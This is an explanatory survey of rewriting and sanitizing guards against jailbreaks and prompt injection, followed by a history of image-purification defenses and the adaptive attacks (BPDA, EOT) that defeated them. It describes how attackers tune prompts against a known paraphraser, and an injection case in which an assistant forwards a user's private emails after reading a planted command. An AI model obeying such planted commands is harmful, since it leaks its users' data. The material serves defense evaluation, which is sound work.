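# Will prompt-rewriting safety guards survive attackers who know they exist?

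## What a rewriting guard does, and what its attacker may know

A rewriting guard is software that changes incoming text before it reaches a language model, called the target model, without changing the model itself. Developers build these guards to counter requests phrased to get help that a chatbot was trained to refuse, and commands that outsiders plant in emails or web pages that an AI assistant later reads. Many of these attacks depend on particular wording, so changing the wording might break the attack while preserving what a legitimate user wanted.

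A preprocessing defense transforms the input and leaves the protected model unchanged. The idea is older than chatbots. From about 2017, researchers tried to protect image classifiers by cleaning pictures before classification, but most of those defenses failed once attackers took the cleaning step into account.

### From prompt to answer

The guard rewrites the user's prompt *x* as *R(x)*. The target model *M* receives only *R(x)*, so the user gets back *M(R(x))*. Some image defenses similarly clean up a picture before classifying it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) circumvented seven of nine image defenses at least in part. They write a classifier with a cleaning step as *f(g(x))*, where *g* is the cleaning step, *f* is the classifier, and *g(x)* ≈ *x*, meaning that the cleaned picture stays close to the original. An adversarial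 example is a picture that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that *f* misclassifies it. The cleaning step is supposed to remove the alteration.

Closeness is harder to measure for text than for images. Software can compare two pictures pixel by pixel, but a paraphrase may share almost no words with the original and still ask the same thing. *R(x)* has to stay close to *x* in meaning, and no measure of meaning is as exact as pixel distance. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison with image defenses that used a generative model to encode and redraw the picture. It described paraphrasing the prompt with a generative model as the natural counterpart for text.

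*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) combines rewriting with risk scoring. Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen. A rewriting model, instructed to keep the user's actual objective and add no new one, produces five versions that state the question more directly. Four language models then score the original and each rewrite for risk, from 0 to 10, and the guard averages the four scores for each text. All six averages are below 3.0, so the guard passes on the original unchanged, meaning *R(x)* = *x*.

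Now suppose the user wants dangerous instructions and wraps the request in a story about a research project. The rewriting model strips the story away and states what the user is after. If the original or any rewrite averages 6.0 or more, the guard blocks the request outright. Say that none does, and that (to invent some figures) the original scores 4.0 and the rewrites score 4.5, 5.0, 5.2, 5.5 and 5.8. The guard subtracts the original's score from the average of the rewrites:

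Δ = 5.2 − 4.0 = 1.2

A positive Δ suggests that the story was hiding a harmful request. The guard then sends *M* the highest-scoring rewrite, the 5.8, with a warning. Wang and colleagues found that the target model is more likely to recognize and refuse a harmful request in its most dangerous-looking form. If Δ is zero or less, the guard sends the original wording with a warning.

### Keeping the meaning, losing the attack

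Every rewriting guard has two jobs, which Jain and colleagues describe for a paraphraser. Ideally, it would preserve natural instructions but "fail to reproduce an adversarial sequence of tokens" accurately enough for the attack to keep working. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads.

Sanitizers, the rewriting guards that delete or neutralize instructions in outside data, have the same two goals. A sanitizer usually leaves the user's request *u* alone and rewrites only the retrieved document *d*, so the model's answer is *M(u, R(d))*. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) calls the goals safety and utility and gives the example of an assistant that sorts spam. The sanitizer should cut a planted command to forward the user's emails but keep the rest of the message, because the spam decision depends on it. *PISanitizer* (2025) adds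 efficiency, meaning that the cleaning should take little computation compared with running the target model. In *CausalArmor* (2026), the sanitizer is itself a language model, instructed in one sentence to remove commands, hidden text and injected prompts and to keep only the facts relevant to the user's request.

The two jobs can conflict. A stated research purpose may be a disguise, or it may be true and necessary for a good answer, and Wang and colleagues concede that no clear linguistic boundary separates the two cases. Documents raise the same difficulty. A colleague's email may say "send Dana the figures by Friday", an instruction the user would want to see in a summary.

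Fixed rules have this problem too. The sanitizer in *SPILLWAY* (2026) works without calling a model. It removes forged markers of who is speaking, text that addresses the AI agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. Presumably it also removes genuine notices of new bank details. Another rule matches the template that the test benchmark uses to wrap its planted instructions. Such a rule will score well on that benchmark, but the score is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who wraps the text differently.

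### Rewriting, blocking and warning

The more familiar kind of guard is a classifier. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) describes ordinary guard models as lightweight systems that detect and filter harmful queries. A classifier either blocks a prompt or passes it on word for word, so any attack it misses reaches the target model intact. A developer can also leave the prompt unchanged and add safety instructions around it, such as a warning after a retrieved email not to disclose private data, but the model still reads everything the attacker wrote. Rewriting aims to keep the attacker's wording away from the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists the three methods as separate mitigations and notes that modifying the input may be expensive or reduce the model's performance. According to *SecurityLingua* (2025), rewriting works with any model and needs no retraining, but it takes time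 and money and makes the user's experience less consistent.

In practice developers combine them. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and it flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten. Refusing that many legitimate prompts would be untenable. They suggest paraphrasing flagged prompts, so that a false alarm gives the user a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. Wang and colleagues' guard does all three things, depending on the scores.

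### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, and any victims are other people. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who takes no part in the conversation, and NIST points out that the user is often the one harmed. Indirect injection is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

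*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case from Google DeepMind's testing. A user regularly asks the Gemini assistant to summarize unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends the user an email with a planted command. Gemini fetches the email, follows the command and forwards the user's private messages to the attacker.

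In a jailbreak, the request and the attack come from one person in one text, so the guard has to work on all of it. An injection arrives in text already known to be untrusted, so the guard can leave the user's words alone. A jailbreaker also reads the model's answer and tries again. In Shi and colleagues' setup, the attacker who sends the email knows neither the private data nor the earlier conversation, so the planted text has to work across many conversations the attacker cannot see. The attacker can still test the text on invented conversations.

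### What the attacker knows

An attack may fail against a guard only because the attacker did not know the guard was there. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of attacker but tests only the weakest. A defense-unaware attacker prepares a prompt *x* against the bare model *M*. A defense-aware attacker knows that some guard alters prompts, but not the rule it uses. A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rule *R* and can tune the attack on the whole system, *M(R(x))*.

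If a guard paraphrases prompts, an attacker unaware of it might rely on a string of odd characters, which almost any paraphrase destroys. An attacker who knows that a guard exists would look for a disguise in the request's meaning, since the guard is supposed to preserve meaning. One who knows the exact rule can run the paraphraser privately and keep only the prompts that still work after paraphrasing.

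*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) used nearly the same scheme for images, testing detectors of altered pictures against attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge. One detector caught 98.5% of the altered handwritten digits that an unaware attacker produced, which would have looked excellent on its own. But an attacker with perfect knowledge fooled the same detector every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

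An attacker's access to the model is separate from their knowledge of the guard. White-box access means having all the model's parameters, while black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access covers the range between, such as when the attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigns to its words, though *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) counts that case as black-box access. With a rewriting guard, the attacker may have different access to the guard and to the model. If a company puts a freely downloadable paraphraser in front of a commercial chatbot, the attacker has white-box access to *R* and black-box access to *M*.

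Jain and colleagues consider white-box robustness only an aspiration for language models and would settle for tests that give the attacker gray-box access. They argue that anyone who holds a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing, and so doesn't need a jailbreak. This is right for jailbreaks but not for indirect injection, where the target is somebody else's running assistant. Retraining a private copy doesn't change the victim's assistant, although the attacker can use the copy for practice.

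Keeping parameters private is also different from keeping the design of the defense private. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, whatever access the attacker has to the model. The defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and the attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random choices made afresh for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

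A rewriting guard may therefore keep its random choices secret, but it should not rely on its rewriting instructions staying secret. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of hidden prompts for certain models and datasets. A guard's instructions are harder to extract because the user normally sees only the target model's answer, but *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) describes tests that let an outsider with black-box access check whether a particular guardrail is in place. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and call a defense's success against such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum".

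### Static and adaptive tests

A static evaluation uses attacks fixed in advance and not adjusted to the defense. An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and designs or optimizes the attack against the complete defended system. Running a well-known attack program with its usual settings is not adaptive, even if the program is strong. Its makers tuned it on older defenses, and Carlini and colleagues warn that it may do poorly against a new one for reasons unrelated to security.

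Google DeepMind's tests show how far results from fixed and adaptive attacks can differ, though the defense tested was training the model to resist injections, not a rewriting guard. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers ran their attack algorithms directly against Gemini 2.5, the best attack extracted the user's passport number in 94.6% of test cases in a calendar task. The test sets differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the team writes that without the adaptive tests it would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

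Researchers disagree about how much computation an adaptive attacker should be allowed. Jain and colleagues propose capping the number of model evaluations, since attacks on text need far more computation than attacks on images, and they give a defense credit for increasing the computation an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker large computing resources and say a defense is not secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. Both positions are defensible, but they suit different questions. A cap shows what an attack costs today, and that cost falls as computing gets cheaper.

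### Counting successes and costs

The usual measure of a guard's first failure, letting attacks through, is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts or test cases in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Researchers apply this definition differently. Jain and colleagues use the fraction of attacks that achieve the jailbreak. Shi and colleagues generate several planted texts with each attack method, pick the one that does best on held-out conversations, and report the share of those conversations in which it steals the private data. An average over all the planted texts would be lower. Nasr and colleagues, who kept each defense's original test procedure where they could, warn that their robustness figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses.

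ASR also means little without utility, which is how well the defended system still serves legitimate requests. A guard that replaced every prompt with a blank line would stop every attack but make the system useless. Against three jailbreak methods, Wang and colleagues' guard achieved an average defense success rate of 91.44% on a version of Llama 3 without safety training and 100% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the guard, the two systems refused 8% and 12% of benign requests, about two percentage points more than without it. They assume the attacker has no access to the safety mechanisms.

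## Cleaning images before classification, 2017 to 2018

By 2017 researchers had reliable ways to fool an image classifier. A classifier computes a score for each class, and anyone who holds its parameters can calculate how much a small change in each pixel would move those scores. This set of sensitivities, one per pixel, is the gradient. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses it once:

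*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is its correct label, and *L* is a loss, a number that rises as the classifier does worse at predicting *y*. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest at the time, is iterative and looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. It could often reduce accuracy to nearly zero.

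### Why cleaning looked promising

These attacks make very small changes, which seemed easy to disrupt. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged attacked photographs from 330 to 331 pixels on each side. This raised the accuracy of a standard classifier, Inception-v3, from 2.6% to 97.8% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. They argued that an iterative attack overfits to the exact network it was built on, so almost any disturbance makes the attack fail.

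*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) offered a theory of why cleaning should work. It started from a common conjecture that natural pictures fill only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. A classifier learns from pictures on that surface and may behave badly just off it, where Meng and Chen expected adversarial examples to lie. If so, moving a picture back to the surface should restore the right label.

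Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) found some support for this in *PixelDefend*. They trained PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable a picture is, on clean photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes. They then attacked test pictures, changing each color value by at most 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. People can barely see such changes, but PixelCNN typically gave the attacked pictures probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean ones. However, random noise of the same size also made pictures improbable, and the classifier still labeled 87% of the noisy pictures correctly. Improbability is therefore not what makes a picture adversarial, and it was an open question whether making a picture probable again would make it safe.

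Cleaning was also convenient, because it needs no knowledge of the attack and a developer can put it in front of a classifier that is already in use. The main alternative, adversarial training, adds attacked pictures to the classifier's training data. The forms that needed less computation protected mostly against the attacks used in training. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested one such classifier on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 69% of pictures correctly under FGSM, the attack used in its training, but 1.84% under an iterative attack called DeepFool.

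### How the cleaners worked

Guo and colleagues compared five transformations, three of them standard image processing:

- **Cropping and rescaling** takes 30 random crops of the picture, enlarges each one, and averages the classifier's predictions.
- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each color value to one of eight levels.
- **JPEG compression** discards fine detail.
- **Total variance minimization** drops pixels at random, about half of them, and builds the smoothest picture that agrees with the rest.
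- **Quilting** replaces each 5-by-5-pixel patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches cut from clean photographs, so no pixel that the attacker touched is left.

Xie and colleagues' defense is simpler. It resizes a 299-pixel-wide picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. It requires no retraining, and it lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on clean pictures by less than three percentage points.

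Other teams used a neural network to redraw the picture. Meng and Chen built their defense, MagNet, around an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it only on clean pictures, so it reconstructs those well and unusual ones badly. If the reconstruction differs too much from the input, a detector rejects the picture. Otherwise the classifier receives the reconstruction, which should lie closer to the manifold of clean pictures.

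Song and colleagues introduced the term purification for redrawing a picture to remove adversarial changes. Later researchers revived the approach with diffusion models. PixelDefend goes through the picture one color value at a time and uses PixelCNN to find the most probable replacement given the pixels before it, within a fixed distance of the original value (16 levels for CIFAR-10). A larger limit would remove more of the attack but might change what the picture shows.

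Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, went further and discarded the input altogether. They trained a generator *G*, which turns a short list of numbers *z* into a realistic picture, and then searched for the *z* whose picture comes closest to the input:

*z*\* = argmin ‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖²

The classifier receives only *G*(*z*\*). No formula gives the best *z*, so the defense searches for it with 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. In principle, this removes an attacker's changes, because the generator never learned to produce them.

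### What the first tests let the attacker know

Most of the impressive early figures came from tests in which the attacker did not take the cleaner into account. In MagNet's main test, the attacker knew everything about the classifier and nothing about the defense's parameters. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.6% to zero. With MagNet in place, accuracy under attack was 93.7%, which is higher than on clean pictures because Meng and Chen also counted an attacked picture as correct if MagNet rejected it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, MagNet scored above 99% against nine of ten attacks.

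Guo and colleagues never tested an attacker who knew the transformation. They first attacked an ordinary classifier, then transformed the attacked pictures. The classifier labeled 40 to 60% of the pictures correctly after cropping, and 30 to 40% after total variance minimization or quilting. Its accuracy on clean photographs was 76%, so no defense could have done much better than that. When they retrained the classifier on quilted pictures but reused the old attacks, quilting stopped 80 to 90% of them. When they designed new attacks against the retrained classifiers, still without accounting for the transformation, accuracy was between 31% and 50% with cropping, total variance minimization and quilting.

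They called an attacker who knows the classifier but is unaware of the defense "gray-box". Meng and Chen used the term for a far more dangerous attacker, who knows everything about the defense except its parameters, so the two papers' gray-box results are not directly comparable.

Xie and colleagues tested three attackers. The first didn't know about the resizing and padding, the second knew and attacked the picture in one fixed size and position, and the third attacked 21 fixed combinations of size and position at once. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, Inception-v3 kept 96.9% accuracy against the first attacker, 97.4% against the second and 62.9% against the third. Under FGSM at its strongest setting, the figures were 52.4%, 51.8% and 32.8%. Attacking 21 combinations worked better than attacking one, so the natural next test was an attack on all of them, but Xie and colleagues ruled it out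 as "computationally impossible".

Combined with an adversarially trained classifier, their defense also came second of 107 entries in the defense track of a competition at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The combination scored 0.924, and the classifier alone scored 0.773. But the organizers tested every defense on the images produced by all the entrants' attacks, so nobody had designed an attack specifically for this defense.

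Meng and Chen ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the autoencoder and classifier together, and accuracy fell to zero. They had expected this because, in their view, a defended classifier is still a classifier and will have adversarial examples of its own as long as it is imperfect. To counter the attack, they trained eight different autoencoders and picked one at random for each picture, which brought accuracy back to about 80%.

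That 80% is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacker in this test built each attack against one of MagNet's eight autoencoders and hoped that MagNet would pick the same one. Accuracy was zero when it did and about 92.5% when it didn't. Seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%, so the result shows only that the attacker guessed right one time in eight. Meng and Chen acknowledged that an attacker could try to fool all eight autoencoders at once, but did not test this. They also wrote that they could not rule out that the available attacks were too weak.

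In PixelDefend's main tests, the attacker had the classifier's parameters but ignored the purification. The strongest attack, which changed pixels by up to 8 levels, cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. PixelDefend raised it to 46%, or to 70% with an adversarially trained classifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the purifier and classifier as one system, but the computation was so deep that the gradient shrank to nothing and the attack left the pictures unchanged. Processing 100 pictures took about ten hours. The researchers took this as evidence that such attacks are hard, and published their code for others to try.

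Only Samangouei and colleagues reported high accuracy against an attacker who knew the whole defense, including its random starting points. Four classifiers protected by Defense-GAN kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy on MNIST under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They attributed this to the attacker having to trace the gradient back through all 200 steps of the search.

### The early breaks

Attackers had already beaten several simpler defenses by then. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining weak defenses makes a strong one. They tested two combinations whose designers had chosen the parts to complement each other, and a third that joined three unrelated methods. An adaptive attacker beat all three combinations and each of their components with only small changes to the images. This matters for image cleaning because developers often respond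 to a broken cleaner by adding another.

Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet within six months of its publication. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), they built adversarial examples that defeated it with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. They also examined APE-GAN, which redraws images with a generative network and has a similar purpose to Defense-GAN. An existing attack defeated it every time without modification.

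MagNet was vulnerable even to some attackers who did not know about it. Its first tests did not include attacks that minimize the L1 distance, which is the sum of the changes over all pixels. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examined these attacks. According to the summary in *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet was less effective against them on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the attacker did not take the defense into account.

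### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues looked for a common cause behind these separate breaks. They examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, another leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. They excluded two defenses with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Four of the nine are cleaners described above: Guo and colleagues' transformations, random resizing and padding, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN.

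Seven of the nine, including all four cleaners, relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. The defense spoils the signal that an attack follows, so the attack fails, but the pictures that fool the classifier still exist. They found three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step of the defense has no usable slope. Rounding is an example, and so is choosing a patch from a library.
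- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defense makes random choices. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random choice gets a poor guide to the others.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defense runs a long chain of computations, such as PixelDefend's pass over every pixel or Defense-GAN's 200-step search. Traced back through the chain, the gradient shrinks toward zero or grows out of control.

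A defender may cause any of these unintentionally, so Athalye and colleagues listed five checks for detecting them. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. An attack with no limit on changes to the picture should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the picture entirely. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Raising the limit on changes should raise the success rate. A result that fails any of these checks suggests that the attack is broken, and is weak evidence about the defense.

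Some of these signs were visible in the original papers. Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, using FGSM at the same strength with full access and with black-box access. For one classifier, the full-access attack left 87.9% accuracy. The black-box attack left 58.6% or 47.9%, depending on which substitute classifier the researchers used to build it. They trained each substitute on a few labeled pictures and the target's outputs. The attacker with less access did far more damage, and the other three classifiers show the same pattern. The full-access attack was most likely following a useless gradient.

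Random resizing and padding produced a similarly odd result. Inception-v3 kept 62.9% accuracy against the iterative Carlini–Wagner version of the 21-combination attack but only 32.8% against the single-step FGSM version. This is weaker evidence, because Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest change that works, while FGSM always uses the maximum change allowed.

### Attacking through a step that has no slope

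An attacker facing a cleaner *g* in front of a classifier *f* needs the gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) with respect to the picture *x*. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of *f* at the cleaned picture multiplied by the gradient of *g*. If *g* rounds its input, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the product is too, and the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the picture.

Athalye and colleagues' solution exploits the defender's own requirement that *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*. A cleaner that meets it behaves roughly like a function that returns its input, and that function has a slope of 1. The attacker can therefore use

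∇ₓ*f*(*g*(*x*)) at *x* = *x̂*  ≈  ∇ₓ*f*(*x*) at *x* = *g*(*x̂*)

where *x̂* is the current picture. In practice the attacker runs the picture through the real cleaner, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. They named the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass is the calculation from picture to score, and the backward pass is the calculation of the gradient from the score back to the picture. BPDA replaces the cleaner only on the backward pass.

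For example, suppose a picture has a single pixel with a brightness of 0.52, and the cleaner rounds it to the nearest multiple of 0.25, which is 0.5. The classifier computes the score *f*(*r*) = *r* − 0.6 from the rounded value *r* and changes its answer when the score is positive. For this pixel, the score is −0.1.

The attacker first tries the true gradient. Raising the pixel to 0.53 or lowering it to 0.51 still gives 0.5 after rounding, so the score does not change. The classifier's slope is 1 and the rounding's slope is 0, so the gradient is 1 × 0 = 0. A gradient attack stops here, and a careless tester would report that the defense had held.

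With BPDA, the attacker treats the slope of the rounding as 1. The estimated gradient is 1 × 1 = 1, so the attacker expects a brighter pixel to raise the score and increases the pixel by 0.11, from 0.52 to 0.63. The real cleaner rounds 0.63 to 0.75, the score becomes 0.15, and the classifier changes its answer.

The step size is not critical. With steps of 0.05, the pixel goes to 0.57 and then 0.62, both of which round to 0.5. The estimated gradient stays at 1, so the attacker keeps going, and the third step reaches 0.67, which rounds to 0.75.

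The example also shows why the attacker has to keep the real cleaner in the forward pass. If the attacker ignored rounding and used the score *x* − 0.6, a pixel of 0.61 would seem to be enough, but the real cleaner would round it to 0.5 and the attack would fail. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the cleaner on both the forward and backward passes was also completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a full-scale cleaner.

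BPDA also works when the non-differentiable step changes its input substantially. On the backward pass, the attacker uses the gradient of a smooth function that roughly imitates the step. The estimated gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually takes more iterations, but the errors tend to average out.

### Averaging over random choices

A randomized cleaner needs a different treatment, because the attacker cannot know which random choice the defense will make. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), which one of them had introduced with other colleagues in 2017. The attacker aims at the average outcome over all the choices the defense might make. If *t* is a transformation drawn from the defense's distribution *T*, then

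∇ E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇*f*(*t*(*x*))] ≈ (1/*k*) · Σᵢ ∇*f*(*tᵢ*(*x*))

where E is the average over *T*. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing *k* transformations, computing the gradient for each and taking the mean. The attacker then takes a step and draws a new set. *k* can be small. For a defense that randomly switches off parts of the classifier, ten samples per step were enough.

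This removes the obstacle that Xie and colleagues had relied on. They assumed that a full attack would have to defeat all 12,528 combinations at once. The attack they tested instead used 21 fixed combinations, and Athalye and colleagues found that it overfitted to them. EOT avoids this by drawing fresh samples at every step, without having to cover the whole set. It cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero and let the attacker choose which wrong label the classifier gave. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten runs, so the result did not depend on a lucky draw. The same method would apply to MagNet's eight autoencoders, where an attacker could average all eight gradients.

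EOT and BPDA combine easily. Of Guo and colleagues' five transformations, only cropping could be beaten with EOT alone, because it is random but has a usable slope. BPDA, with the identity as the stand-in, was enough against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, which have no usable slope but are not random. Athalye and colleagues used both methods against total variance minimization and quilting, which Guo and colleagues had considered the strongest because they are random and also lack a usable slope. Accuracy fell to zero at the smallest size of change that Guo and colleagues had considered, where the best transformations had previously kept it above 60%. Athalye and colleagues note that the defense may be stronger if the attacker lacks full information about the exact quilting process.

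BPDA alone was enough to break PixelDefend, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. Song and colleagues' own attack had failed at tracing a gradient through the purification of every pixel, a step that BPDA avoids. Putting PixelDefend in front of a strong adversarially trained classifier gave no more protection than the classifier alone.

### Adversarial examples that look natural

Defense-GAN was the only defense that Athalye and colleagues broke only in part. They tried two attacks on it, and these are the most informative about cleaning as an approach.

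For defenses with a long internal search, they proposed changing what the attacker searches over. The attacker looks for a function *h* whose outputs the cleaner would leave alone, so that *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*), and then searches over *z* instead of over pixels. For Defense-GAN, *h* is the generator itself. The attacker looks for a *z* that minimizes

‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖² + *c* · ℓ(*G*(*z*))

The left-hand term keeps the generated picture close to the original *x*, the term ℓ falls as the picture fools the classifier, and *c* sets their relative weight. The gradient passes through the generator once and bypasses the 200-step search.

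The search succeeded every time on MNIST, in under a minute per picture. The changes were on average 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. The generator can therefore draw pictures that look like the original digit but that the classifier gets wrong, and a perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave them unchanged. This undercuts the theory behind all the redrawing defenses that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural pictures, at least as far as a generator can represent that manifold.

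In the actual Defense-GAN, the search often ends at a slightly different picture from the best one, which was enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time and left 55% accuracy. The remaining accuracy seems to come from the search's imprecision, which nobody designed as a protection, and a better attack on the search might remove it.

| Defense | Test pictures | Accuracy under attack in the original tests | Attacker in those tests | Accuracy left by Athalye and colleagues |
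|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five transformations (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | Over 60% for the best | Did not know the transformation | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | ImageNet | 32.8% | Knew the method, attacked 21 fixed combinations | 0% |
| PixelDefend (Song and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | Attacked the classifier alone | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues) | MNIST | 91.6 to 98.9% | Knew everything, including random starting points | 55% |

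The rows are not comparable because the pictures and the permitted changes differ. The original figures for Defense-GAN come from the Carlini–Wagner attack on four classifiers.

Thermometer encoding is the closest to a cleaner of the other three defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients. It turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros before classification. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and BPDA reduced that to zero. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, the attack reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%, which is less than adversarial training achieves alone.

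Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for two defenses, both of which train the classifier on attacked pictures and leave the input unchanged. The stronger one, an adversarial training method by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of about 8 levels, while PixelDefend kept 9% under the same limit. Madry's method is far from secure, but it kept that accuracy against an attacker who knew exactly what the defense was.

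Athalye and colleagues also rejected the argument that a defense is stronger if attacking it takes more computation, which Song and colleagues had supported with their ten hours of computation. They write that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than an otherwise equally robust one that takes one second. This is fair when a faster attack is waiting to be found, as it was here, but less so when attacks stay slow. The original PixelDefend tests could not show which was the case.

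In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (April 2018), Athalye and Carlini applied the same methods to two defenses due to appear at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with their neighbors and then smooths the image. The high-level representation guided denoiser is a neural network trained to remove changes that disturb the classifier's internal features. The attacks cut the accuracy of both defended classifiers to 0%.

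## Random and generative image cleaning, 2019 to 2025

After 2018, designers of image-cleaning defenses mostly either added far more randomness, hoping that attackers could no longer average over it, or replaced older image generators with diffusion models, which produce more convincing pictures. Both groups now tested against attackers who knew about the defense, and both reported strong results that better attacks later overturned. Randomized smoothing, a smaller line of work, offers a mathematical guarantee against small changes to an image, and that guarantee still holds.

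### A barrage of transformations

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2019), Raff, Sylvester and colleagues proposed combining many weak transformations into one strong defense, called BaRT. For each picture, BaRT picks several transformations at random and applies them in random order with random settings. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the transformations come from ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and color changes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of possible sequences as *n*!/(*n* − *k*)! for *k* transformations chosen out of *n*. Choosing 5 out of 25 gives 6,375,600 sequences, before counting the settings, compared with 12,528 combinations for random resizing and padding.

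Raff and colleagues tested BaRT with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that pulls the picture back inside the permitted limit after every step. They added EOT to handle the randomness and BPDA to handle transformations without a usable slope. On ImageNet, they reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work and some protection even against changes of 32 levels per color value.

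Three years later, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that this attack had been much weaker than it looked. They rebuilt BaRT, because its designers could not release the code or the trained models, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16 levels. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and had used the imitators' slopes in place of the real ones. Sitawarin and colleagues kept the rest of the attack and varied the slopes:

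| Slopes the attacker used | Accuracy left, all 26 transformations | Accuracy left, the 21 with a usable slope |
|---|---|---|
| Trained imitators for most transformations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| A slope of 1 for every transformation | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| True slopes where they exist, imitators elsewhere | 25.24% | n/a |
| True slopes throughout | n/a | 26.06% |

Without an attack, accuracy was about 88%. The imitators did worse than simply assuming a slope of 1. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each pixel of an imitator's output depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping can move part of a 224-pixel-wide picture much further. The imitators were also trained on untouched photographs, but in the attack they received pictures that other transformations had already changed. And because the attacker multiplies the slopes along the whole chain, one bad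 imitator can spoil the result.

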